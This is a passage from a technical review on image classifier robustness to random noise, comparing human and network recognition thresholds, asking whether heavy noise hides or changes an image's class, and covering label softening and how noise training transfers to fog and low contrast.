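At noise levels where most people were wrong more often than right, the pictures still contained enough information for a network to do better. People's failure to recognise a picture therefore does not prove that it contains no usable information.

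The average human threshold, an SSNR of 0.255, lies inside the network's training range, which went down to 0.2. The network therefore outperformed people at noise levels it had trained on, which is not evidence of extrapolation. In a commentary on the experiment, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) describes the network's threshold as only slightly lower than the human one and notes how hard it is to give people and machines comparable conditions. Here, the network had trained on 20,800 pictures from the 16 categories, whereas the people had no comparable training with noisy pictures.

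The amount of training may also explain why Dodge and Karam found the opposite. Their study used only 250 training pictures, 25 for each breed. The task was also harder, since dog breeds differ in small details. Participants had as much time as they wanted.

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, made the comparison fairer by giving people practice. Twenty people practised on 800 noisy pictures in four sessions of about an hour, with feedback after each picture. Six convolutional networks that had already learned from clean pictures were trained on noisy versions of the same 800. The researchers measured people's thresholds before and after the practice, using new pictures shown for 200 milliseconds.

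The trained networks had lower thresholds than people before practice (p = 0.025). People improved with practice, and the difference was then no longer significant (p = 0.40). This suggests that much of the networks' advantage came from training that people had lacked, although with only 20 people and six networks it does not establish that the two are equal. The networks might also have improved with more pictures, so neither threshold is a final limit.

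A second experiment tested what people learn from such practice. One group of 16 trained only on animals and another group of 16 only on objects such as jeeps and teapots. Each group improved on the categories it had practised, but not significantly on the others. People seem to have learned what particular kinds of object look like in noise, since a general way of filtering out noise should have helped with both. Networks behaved similarly if they had first trained on mild noise until they matched unpractised people.

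### Some pictures survive more noise than others

Thresholds differ greatly between pictures, which an average doesn't show. Jang and colleagues measured these differences in a second experiment with 20 other people. Each picture emerged slowly from pure noise, its SSNR rising by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds, until the viewer pressed a key and named the category. Correct answers earned more money at lower SSNR levels, so people had a reason not to wait. They answered correctly 90.3% of the time, and each picture's threshold was the average SSNR of its correct answers.

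To check how reliable these thresholds were, the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into two random halves. The thresholds from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.94, so people largely agreed on which pictures were hard. The researchers then found the SSNR at which each network reached 90% accuracy on each picture, using 50 noise patterns per level. The correlation with human thresholds was 0.53 for the noise-trained VGG-19 and 0.24 for the version trained only on clean pictures. The two networks therefore account for about 28% and 6% of the variation in human thresholds between pictures (the squared correlations).

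Noise training made the network more like people as well as more tolerant of noise. People also marked the parts of each picture that had helped them, and in heavy noise only the noise-trained network used similar parts. But with a correlation of 0.53, many pictures are still easier for people than for the network, or the reverse, so a network's threshold for a particular picture is a poor substitute for asking people about it.

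The thresholds from this experiment do not convert into thresholds for single noisy photographs, because each sequence began with a noise pattern alone and kept it throughout. A program that stored the first frame could subtract it from a later one and recover most of the picture almost immediately. People can't do this in their heads, but watching the object emerge may still help them.

### People and current models

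The networks that did much worse than people in 2017 are no longer representative. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, compared people with ten networks on eight categories. They added uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale (σ of about 0.29). People reached 90.8% accuracy when the pictures appeared for 267 milliseconds. The more modern networks averaged 86.6%, and two of them were almost as accurate as on clean pictures, but four classic networks did far worse.

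This comparison favours people, because Klein and colleagues chose the noise to hurt networks as much as possible without hurting people more than necessary, and raised it until the modern networks fell below 90%. Even so, the 4-point difference is small compared with the gaps of 2017.

Many current models also learn from pictures collected on the web, where noise is common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C, including noise. Nobody knows the strongest noise these models were trained on, so a test in strong noise may not be extrapolation. Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best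 people.

None of the six distortions is random pixel noise, so this result does not settle whether current models can recognise images in stronger noise than people can. The general-purpose models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had difficulty with the new distortions, but much stronger models have since replaced them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Klein and colleagues give a 50% threshold in Gaussian noise for any model, so their results cannot be compared directly with the human figure of 0.255.

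### The human threshold as a stopping point

Some researchers use human performance to decide which tests are worth interpreting. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 combinations of damage type and severity by how far they lowered human accuracy. In the hardest group, people performed at chance. Xu and colleagues consider these conditions less interesting because they suggest "little or no recognisable information". People also stopped making the same mistakes as one another, so there was little human behaviour left for a model to match. As a related precaution, *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of vision-language models, used mild noise (levels of 15, 25 and 40, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale) and checked before testing that the strongest level had not destroyed the evidence in the pictures.

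This practice makes sense when people define the label. An ImageNet picture is labelled "dog" because people looked at the clean version and called it a dog, and users usually want a classifier to recognise what a person would. If people can also recognise the noisy picture, a network that fails has missed information that is definitely there. But if people can't recognise it, the information may still be there, as the noise-trained VGG-19 demonstrates. Errors at noise levels below the human threshold therefore clearly count against a network, but the threshold is not an upper limit on what a network could achieve. It is also less relevant when the label comes from another source, such as a laboratory test that confirmed the diagnosis for a scan.

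The threshold also depends on how much time people have. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, people averaged about 40% across all types of picture after 17 milliseconds, and the researchers think accuracy on noisy pictures might have kept rising beyond 267 milliseconds. Subramanian and colleagues left noisy pictures on the screen and asked people to respond after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Accuracy rose with the time allowed and was higher still without a deadline, although people may also have done better because they no longer had to listen for a timing signal. A threshold measured at 200 milliseconds therefore understates how much noise people can handle when they have time to study the picture.

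The number of categories can matter as much. Suppose a viewer scores every category with random error of the same size, the correct category has a fixed advantage, and the viewer picks the highest score. If the advantage is just large enough for 50% accuracy with 16 categories, the same viewer gets about 63% with 8 and 89% with 2. In a brain-scanning experiment by Jang and colleagues, people only had to say whether an object was an animal. They were right 98.5% of the time at an SSNR of 0.4 (σ = 0.25), though they also had four seconds per picture and saw the same few objects repeatedly. A 50% threshold would be meaningless with two categories, because guessing achieves it.

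A noise threshold measured on one dataset may not apply to another with a different image size. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had 60 students classify clean CIFAR-10 pictures without a time limit. They averaged 93.9%, so people misclassify about 6% of these small pictures even without added noise. Averaging a picture down from 224 to 32 pixels across would reduce noise of σ = 0.49 to σ = 0.07. If human thresholds scale even roughly this way, testing on CIFAR-10 at the ImageNet threshold of 0.49 would include many pictures that people could not recognise.

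## Does heavy noise change what an image shows, or only hide it?

Testing a classifier in very heavy noise is open to an objection about what the image still shows:

1. A robustness test counts an answer as correct if it matches the clean image's label, which makes sense only if the noise leaves the image's content intact.
2. Heavy noise alters that content.
3. The original label may then be wrong for the noisy image, so a classifier that gives another answer has not failed.
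4. A classifier that keeps giving the original label may be ignoring a real change, so its success is not clearly a virtue.

The objection depends on what "alters" means in step 2. Noise could hide the class, so that nobody can tell whether the picture shows a dog or a cat. It could also change the class, so that a picture of a dog becomes good evidence of a cat. Steps 3 and 4 require the class to change, but independent random noise nearly always only hides it. Deliberately chosen changes are different, and the best evidence for the objection comes from them.

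### Where researchers stop the test

Several researchers limit their tests to damage that still lets a person tell what the image shows. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage, including two kinds of noise, to images of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer consider it critical that "the perceived label of corrupted images remains invariant to a human subject", and they checked this by inspecting the images.

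Hu, Salay and colleagues set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). About 2,000 people looked for cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including Gaussian noise. The researchers scored the visible loss of quality from 0 (none) to 1 (total) and estimated the range over which people's performance did not drop. For artificial frost, this range ended at 0.84. Their rule requires that a classifier's accuracy not drop within the range either, and it sets no requirement beyond that range.

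In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) used distances between images instead of human judgements. They found the smallest distance between any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value, and capped the noise at half that distance, or 27/255. Noise below the cap cannot turn two images from different classes into the same noisy image, so a classifier could in principle label every noisy image correctly.

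This cap is much stricter than necessary for random noise. Suppose two images differ by an average of 0.05 per pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale, and the noise is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, nearly twice the cap. A noisy version of one image could also have come from the other only if all 3,072 of its values were within 0.2 of the other image's values, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁸.

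Some limits on noise aren't about whether it changes what an image shows. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020), for example, mainly uses noise variances from 0.001 to 0.050 (σ of about 0.03 to 0.22) because such levels look realistic. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which compares vision-language models with people, classes Gaussian noise among the edits that leave an object's shape and structure alone, but it adds each level of noise on top of the last, so the total grows faster than the level number. If the σ of the added noise rises by one step per level, the total σ after five levels is 7.4 steps, not 5, ignoring any clipping.

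*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image damage, up to complete distortion, and kept the original label as the correct answer throughout. Its main score penalizes a network only by how much more accurate people are, so a network isn't penalized for failing where people fail too. None of the networks tested matched people over the whole range, although newer networks have since come much closer in moderate noise.

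Heavy noise does not always destroy an image's content, even when σ is large enough to suggest that it would. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) considers an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. Smoothing against this attacker requires noise that "will eventually dominate the useful information in the images", because the required σ grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and so with image width. But the averaging calculation behind Cohen and colleagues' hummingbird example shows that the tolerable σ grows at least as fast when the same picture is rendered with more pixels, so higher resolution alone need not make the noise dominate.

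### Why random noise hides the class

Noise hides the class when the probability of each class drifts towards its base rate, the share of all images that belong to that class, and changes the class when another class becomes highly probable. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, describe unclassifiable images as having nearly equal probabilities for all labels, which is right when the classes are equally common.

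Heavy noise rarely changes what an image shows, as the case of two equally likely images a distance D apart illustrates. As the noise level σ grows, the log-odds in favour of the true image shrink towards zero, so the odds approach even.

The wrong image gets a probability of at least 90% when the log-odds fall to −ln 9 (about −2.2) or lower. This is most likely when σ is slightly less than half of D, and even then it happens for only 1.8% of noise patterns. At σ = D, it happens for 0.35%. With more classes, noise can still give a wrong class a probability of at least 90% in at most 10% of images, because a class with that probability is wrong at most one time in ten.

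Random noise seldom makes one image look like another because it is spread over too many directions. For two CIFAR-10 pictures about 14 apart in Euclidean distance, noise of σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, twice the distance between them. But it typically moves one picture only 0.5 towards or away from the other, less than 4% of the way.

When classes differ only in fine details, D is smaller and less noise is enough to hide the class. Two dog breeds that differ only in their ears may become indistinguishable while the image still clearly shows a dog. The probability then spreads over similar breeds instead of all classes. The 1.8% limit does not depend on D, so noise seldom makes one breed look convincingly like another, even when the two are similar.

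Low-resolution digits seem more vulnerable because a small change can turn one into another, but random noise is unlikely to hit the right pixels. In one example from research on deliberate changes, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Salt-and-pepper noise that replaces a tenth of the pixels at random would hit all 20 only about once in 10²⁰ tries.

When noise hides a small lesion in a medical scan, it can look as if the noise has turned the scan into a healthy one. Suppose that 1% of scans contain a lesion and that noise hides it completely. The probability of a lesion in any scan then returns to 1%, so the best single guess is "healthy" for every scan, including those with lesions. That guess comes from the base rate, not from any evidence of health in the noisy scan.

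Noise can also look like a lesion. Suppose a lesion appears as a spot three standard deviations brighter than its surroundings and could be in any of 1,000 places. Noise alone then produces an average of 1.35 spots at least that bright per scan. Someone used to clean scans might report one as a lesion, but a classifier trained on noisy scans could learn that such spots are common and are weak evidence of a lesion. An image can therefore seem to have changed class only because someone misread the noise.

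### Deliberate changes can really change the class

Most research on adversarial robustness concerns classifiers that are too sensitive, so that a tiny change to an image alters their answer even though the image still shows the same thing. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that are too invariant and keep their answer even when a change makes the image show something else.

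In one example, they replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The change had a length of 19, and they call random noise of the same length imperceptible. If the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, such noise has a σ of only about 0.05.

A classifier that ignores every change of length 19 or less must ignore the pineapple, but one that ignores only smaller changes may still react to harmless noise of length 19. A better distance measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

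In a demonstration on MNIST digits, a program found a similar digit from another class, shifted or rotated it slightly, and changed each pixel of the original towards it by up to 0.4 on a 0 to 1 scale. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits the program had altered, and for 88% of those a researcher had altered by hand.

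An existing classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's new judgements only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that altering the digits did not change their correct labels.

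Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem because the standard test set contains no such altered digits. A classifier can do well on that set by using features that survive large changes but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but an 8 drawn with thinner strokes is still an 8 even though it has fewer bright pixels.

Excessive invariance also extended beyond the training range. Classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist changes of 0.2 did worse than undefended ones on changes of 0.3 or more that altered an image's true class. Resistance to ordinary attacks does not extend in the same way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that an MNIST classifier trained against changes of 0.3 had 91% accuracy under attacks of that size but 15% at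 0.4.

Shaeiri and colleagues looked for the largest deliberate change to an image that a network can learn to resist. Training from scratch failed for changes larger than about 0.35, but starting from a network already trained at 0.3 gave 90% accuracy at 0.4. The earlier failure therefore came from the training method, not from a limit set by the images.

If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.5, they can turn the whole image mid-grey and erase the digit, which limits how accurate any classifier can be. Yet a network trained at 0.5 initially seemed to reach 80% accuracy. Stronger attacks reduced this to between 14% and 20%, so the original attack had been too weak. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against changes of 32/255 reached only 16% accuracy against changes of that size and 33% on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which changes of this size could blend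 one CIFAR-10 class into another.

Shaeiri and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how much deliberate changes differ from random noise. For example, if the images in two classes form round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 apart, the best classifier errs on 2.3% of clean images. If an attacker can move each image by 2, half the distance between the centres, the error rises to 50%. Random noise of length 2 spread over 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of only 0.036 per value and leaves the error at 2.3%.

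*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) presents mathematical limits on robustness that apply to any image classifier, including a person labelling pictures on a screen. A classifier that matches human judgement should therefore change its answer after some small changes to an image, because a person would. This supports step 4 of the objection for deliberately chosen changes, but it does not show that a classifier should stop recognising a dog when random noise is added to the image.

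Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction. They count an image as evidence of excessive invariance only if people would give it a different label, and they put images that nobody can label into a separate "garbage class". Heavy random noise mostly produces garbage-class images, so the experiments do not show that a classifier is wrong to recognise them.

### The right answer when the class is hidden

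When noise hides an image's class, a classifier can give its single best guess, give a probability for every class, or decline to answer. Training on the original labels allows any of these. Suppose that 70% of the noisy images that look a certain way came from cats and 30% from dogs. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Its average over these images is lowest when the network gives 70% to cats and 30% to dogs. With enough data and successful training, the network therefore learns to give suitably uncertain answers, even though each label names only one class.

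This fails when the network memorises its training pictures, as the CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues probably did. It was nearly always right on those pictures, so training rarely penalised it for high confidence.

Softened labels are one possible remedy. Instead of 100% "truck", the training target for a damaged picture might be 75% "truck", with the rest spread over the other classes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, applied this to cropping, which can remove much of an object. Their formula for the target probability of the original class is

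p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)²,

where v is the visible share of the image and p_min is chance accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a half-visible picture keeps a target of about 75%, and a blank one has a target of 1%. They based the shape of the curve on human recognition of partly hidden objects.

With an 18-layer residual network, this method reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.8% to 18.3%. Cropping more heavily without softening the labels raised the error by about 2 points. Liu and colleagues also suggest giving more of the remaining probability to similar classes, so that a mostly hidden truck would count partly as other vehicles. This would suit noisy images well, since noise often hides an object's exact class before it hides the general kind of object.

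Siedel, Gupta and colleagues extended the method to noise in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025). They used human recognition data from Dodge and Karam to set a minimum target of 30% for the original class. They trained networks with noise over the whole image or in a square patch, and repeated each setting five times. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with corrupted accuracy averaged over 19 kinds of damage at five severities.

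| Damage added in training | Clean accuracy, original labels | Clean accuracy, softened labels | Corrupted accuracy, original labels | Corrupted accuracy, softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 91.7% | 91.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Noise in a patch | 94.3% | 94.8% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Cropping | 95.1% | 96.0% | 73.4% | 71.9% |

Softening made almost no difference for noise over the whole image, but this is weak evidence about heavy noise, because the maximum strength was only 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. The published formula lowers the target for the original class by at most 0.7 percentage points if that figure is a standard deviation, or 7 points if it is a variance. The patch noise was up to ten times as strong, and the formula can lower its target by about 26 points, which may explain why softening had a larger effect there.

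The benefit disappeared when training combined many kinds of transformation. When the target could fall to chance, softening the labels reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 62.6% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.0% to 26.4% on TinyImageNet. Siedel and colleagues (2025) suggest that too much uncertainty in the labels stops the network from learning to ignore the corruption.

Softening can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose there are ten classes and a noisy image has a 70% probability of being a cat. If the training target gives 60% to the original class and splits the other 40% evenly among the remaining nine, the best output for "cat" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4/9, or about 43%. The network still picks the right class, but its confidence is too low. Softening is therefore most useful as a correction for memorising, and the amount needs testing.

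Declining to answer makes sense when wrong answers are penalised heavily. In one experiment, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only if the best guess has more than an 80% chance of being right. A network trained to predict these rewards tended to abstain on unfamiliar images, because abstaining is the best choice without seeing the image. Outputs generally drifted towards caution, but not under deliberate attacks.

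*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a network to give low-confidence answers on deliberately altered images, and rejects low-confidence answers. According to *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), the training target for an unchanged image is full confidence in its class, and it moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the change grows, reaching them at the largest change used in training. The network can then also reject images with larger changes than it was trained on.

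This rule is a safety measure, not a description of what the image shows, since a person may still recognise an image that the network must treat as unreadable. Applying the same rule to random noise could teach a network to ignore class information that it might have used. A network trained only on clean images may also abstain because the noise is unfamiliar, even at a level where a noise-trained network would usually be right.

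### When the original label is still a fair target

Whether the original label remains correct depends on what it means. If "dog" records what stood in front of the camera, adding noise to the file later can't make it false. But the label could also describe what a person can see in the image, and then the right label for a very noisy image may be "unrecognisable". Most researchers who run these tests don't specify which meaning they use. The objection is much stronger under the second meaning, which Mu and Gilmer use to set their limits, as do Hu and colleagues.

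Under the first meaning, the original label is a fair target as long as any class information survives. Some errors are unavoidable because even the best possible classifier would make them, but the rest are failures. A network that scores at chance in noise where Khilar's network did far better has missed information that the images still contained. People's inability to recognise an image doesn't show that an error was unavoidable, because noise-trained networks have outperformed people in heavy noise.

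A single error proves little, however, because noise sometimes makes an image look more like the wrong class, and even the best possible classifier would then make the same mistake. Only the error rate over many images can separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones.

Success in random noise is stronger evidence that a classifier uses the image than success under deliberate changes. If someone turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier can keep the original label simply by ignoring the change. A classifier that ignores noisy images can't beat chance when the classes are equally common, so above-chance accuracy on a large, fair test with new images shows that class information survived the noise and that the classifier uses it.

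This defence does not apply to consistency, which Shen and colleagues measure alongside accuracy. Consistency is the share of images for which a network gives the same answer before and after the image is damaged. A network that always answers "bottle" is perfectly consistent, even on pure noise. High consistency in heavy noise can therefore mean that the network is ignoring the image's content, as step 4 describes.

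Even when a classifier answers correctly, it may rely on features that people would not accept as a reason for the answer. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit, averaging all 784 pixels reduces the noise to 1/28 of its strength, so overall brightness remains measurable long after the strokes have disappeared. A network could use brightness to identify an "8" correctly more often than chance. The original label would still be correct, but the network would not have recognised the digit's shape.

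## Does success in stronger noise show robustness in general?

Success in stronger noise is good evidence that a network will cope with similar noise, but weak evidence that it will cope with other kinds of damage or deliberate attacks. A network that recognises objects through heavy noise may do far worse than an ordinary one when contrast is low, and a deliberate change a thousand times smaller than the noise can still fool it. Most of the evidence on how far noise tolerance carries over to other problems comes from noise-trained networks tested within their training range, but there is no reason to expect tolerance beyond that range to carry over further.

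### Other kinds of noise

Training on Gaussian noise also helps with most other kinds of random noise. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on shot noise (random variation in how much light arrives), speckle noise (which is stronger in brighter pixels) and impulse noise. Training on pictures with Gaussian noise of σ between 0 and 0.1, rather than on clean pictures, raised accuracy from 59.3% to 91.8% on shot noise, from 62.8% to 91.1% on speckle noise and from 53.3% to 81.5% on impulse noise.

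Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite in 2018, when their network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment used much stronger noise than theirs, which may explain part of the difference. The direction of transfer may also matter. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched, so a network can learn to ignore the corrupted pixels and use the rest, a strategy that fails when the noise alters every pixel.

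Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise of each type a network tolerates. They drew a noise pattern, scaled it up until the network misclassified the picture, and recorded the length of the noise at that point. For a 50-layer residual network trained on clean ImageNet pictures, the median length was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. After training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the medians were 74.8 and 74.9, so the training raised tolerance for uniform noise just as much as for Gaussian noise. A likely reason is that the network's first layer adds up many pixel values. Sums of many independent random values nearly follow a bell curve whatever the distribution of each value, so uniform and Gaussian noise of equal σ have similar effects on this layer.

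Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network to generate the random noise that most confused the classifier. This noise was still independent from pixel to pixel, but the generator could choose the distribution of the values. The noise-trained classifier tolerated this noise only up to a median length of 31.8, less than half of what it tolerated in Gaussian noise, while the ordinary classifier tolerated 15.7. Noise training therefore doubled the tolerance for both kinds of noise, but a threshold measured in Gaussian noise would greatly overstate how much of the generated noise the noise-trained classifier could handle.

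In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) trained networks to give similar probabilities for a clean picture and for noisy copies of it, with σ drawn at random for each copy. They report that this improved robustness to unfamiliar types of noise by 4.2 to 18.4% over adversarial training and other strong methods.

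### Fog and low contrast

Training on noise can make a network much less accurate on other kinds of corruption. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues tested on pictures with reduced contrast or artificial fog. One network was trained on clean pictures, and the other two were trained on pictures with added noise, with σ between 0 and the stated maximum.

| Damage and severity | Clean training | σ up to 0.1 | σ up to 0.4 |
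|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Low contrast, middle | 93.7% | 63.7% | 36.5% |
| Low contrast, severest | 85.7% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 91.5% | 78.9% |
| Fog, middle | 94.0% | 77.9% | 52.0% |
| Fog, severest | 76.6% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

The ordinary network still labels most pictures correctly at the most severe contrast reduction, while both noise-trained networks score not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Training on heavier noise increases the loss of accuracy at every severity.

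This is hard to see in an average over all kinds of damage. Across 15 kinds, training with σ up to 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, but the entire gain came from the three kinds of noise. On the other twelve, average accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.4%. That small drop is the net result of large gains and large losses. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 79.6% on glass blur (which scrambles nearby pixels) and from 74.0% to 89.0% on pixelation, but it fell by 33 points on low contrast and 19 on fog. Training with σ up to 0.4 gave an average of about 72% on the same twelve.

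### Why noise training might favour coarse features

Gaussian pixel noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas most of the variation in photographs is in coarse structure. Noise therefore swamps fine detail first, so training on noisy pictures encourages a network to rely on coarse shapes and patches of colour. Accordingly, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) assume in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* that a network robust to noise has probably learned to rely little on high frequencies.

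This account fits the gains on pixelation and JPEG compression, which mostly damage fine detail, and the losses in fog, which spreads a smooth haze over the coarse structure. But it doesn't fit all the blur results. Blur removes fine detail and leaves coarse shapes in place, so a network that relies on coarse shapes should classify blurred images well. The accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network trained with σ up to 0.1 fell from 81.2% to 71.6% on motion blur and from 85.5% to 80.0% on defocus blur.

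Low contrast probably also causes trouble because training with noise teaches the network to ignore small variations. At σ = 0.1, every part of a training picture contains random variations of about 0.1 that are unrelated to the class. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, reducing its contrast to a tenth lowers that to 0.025, a quarter of the noise level. The network may then discard the object as noise. The class information is still there, because no noise covers the faint picture, but training contained no faint pictures without noise. Heavier training noise teaches the network to ignore larger variations, which would explain why σ up to 0.4 did more harm than σ up to 0.1.

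If this is right, a classifier could tolerate noise without the loss. Suppose lowering the contrast moves every pixel the same proportion of the way towards the picture's mean. Standardising each picture by its own mean and standard deviation, as described earlier for bias-free networks and wrappers, would then undo the change, apart from rounding. Fog would be harder to correct because its thickness varies across the picture.

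### When noise training helps with other damage

Rusak and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They took a residual network already trained on clean ImageNet pictures and continued training it with noise added to half of the pictures. Of the noise levels they tried, σ of about 0.5 worked best. On the twelve kinds of damage in ImageNet-C other than noise, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%). The largest gains were on glass blur (27% to 38%), pixelation (45% to 55%) and JPEG compression (53% to 62%).

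Accuracy in fog, however, fell from 46% to 44%, and accuracy at low contrast stayed at 39%. The two groups therefore agree that noise training doesn't help with either, though they differ on how much it hurts.

The disagreement is also smaller on ImageNet than the CIFAR-10 table suggests. Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on uncompressed ImageNet pictures with nine kinds of damage other than noise. Noise training raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 49.4%, a gain of 3.0 points, compared with 4.8 for Rusak and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments may account for the remaining gap.

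Image size matters most for the CIFAR-10 results. By the averaging argument, σ = 0.1 on an image 32 pixels wide does about as much damage as σ = 0.7 on the same image at 224 pixels. Ford and colleagues' "mild" CIFAR-10 noise therefore had a stronger effect than the strongest noise Rusak and colleagues recommend for ImageNet.

The two groups also used different amounts of noise on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues drew σ uniformly between 0 and 0.4, so σ² averaged 0.4²/3, or 0.053. Rusak and colleagues used σ = 0.5 on half the pictures, so σ² averaged 0.125, more than twice as much. The ratio would be above nine if Ford and colleagues' ImageNet figures use the −1 to 1 scale. In another run, Rusak and colleagues drew σ at random from the five levels in ImageNet-C, and σ² averaged only 0.027. The gain on other damage was then 2.9 points, almost the same as Ford and colleagues found.

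The training schedule and the test files differed as well. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, which gave better results than starting from scratch, and tested on the compressed ImageNet-C files. On those files, the losses that Ford and colleagues found on fog and contrast nearly vanish, and noise-trained and ordinary networks are within 0.2 points of each other on average.

Even where noise training helps with other kinds of damage, the network that handles noise best may not handle the others best. The network trained on the five ImageNet-C levels scored 67% on that benchmark's Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network trained at 0.5. On damage other than noise, it scored lower, at 45.2% compared with 47.1%. Training against the learned worst-case noise nearly doubled the median tolerance for Gaussian noise, from 74.8 to 136.7, but raised accuracy on other damage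 only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

### Newer evidence on mixing noise with clean pictures

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) varied how often a network trains on noise. In each pass through the CIFAR-100 training set, either all pictures were clean or all were noisy. The table shows error rates for Gaussian noise, so lower is better.

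| Training schedule | Error on clean pictures | Error on damage other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| No noisy passes | 25.7% | 47.1% |
| One noisy pass after every five clean ones | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| Clean and noisy passes in alternation | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Noise in every pass | 43.4% | 51.9% |

Training on noise reduced the network's error on other kinds of damage when it also trained on clean pictures, but increased that error when it trained only on noisy ones. This supports Rusak and colleagues' practice of leaving half the training pictures clean.

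Wiemann and colleagues also report small improvements on ImageNet pictures with fog or low contrast. With one noisy pass after every five clean ones, a vision transformer's error fell from 70.7% to 67.3% in fog and from 81.8% to 79.3% at low contrast. A 50-layer residual network improved by less than a percentage point on each. The residual network's results are hard to interpret because it misclassified 89.1% of damaged pictures even without noise training. Rusak and colleagues started from a network of the same design that misclassified 60.8%. The two networks did about equally well on clean pictures, so something other than noise training must differ between the experiments.

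Gaussian noise usually helped the transformer more, and salt-and-pepper noise usually helped the residual network more. Wiemann and colleagues think each type counteracts a particular weakness. Convolutional networks tend to focus on small groups of pixels, which salt-and-pepper noise disrupts, while transformers tend to pick up faint patterns across the whole image, which Gaussian noise hides.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, instead looked for early filters in a network that were already robust. They compared each filter's outputs on clean and damaged pictures, kept the half whose outputs changed least, and replaced the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of those they kept. They damaged these pictures with both noise and contrast changes, so their results do not show what a network can learn from noise alone.

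Improvement on noise did not guarantee improvement on other image corruptions. Yang and colleagues measured the errors of a 50-layer residual network relative to those of AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100, so lower is better. The score improved from 67.5 to 57.0 on Gaussian noise and barely changed on contrast (46.3 to 45.9), but it worsened from 48.8 to 52.5 in fog and from 46.4 to 50.2 under brightness changes. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the fog score improved from 50.8 to 44.3. Better noise tolerance therefore does not always worsen performance in fog, and the effect depends on the network and training method.

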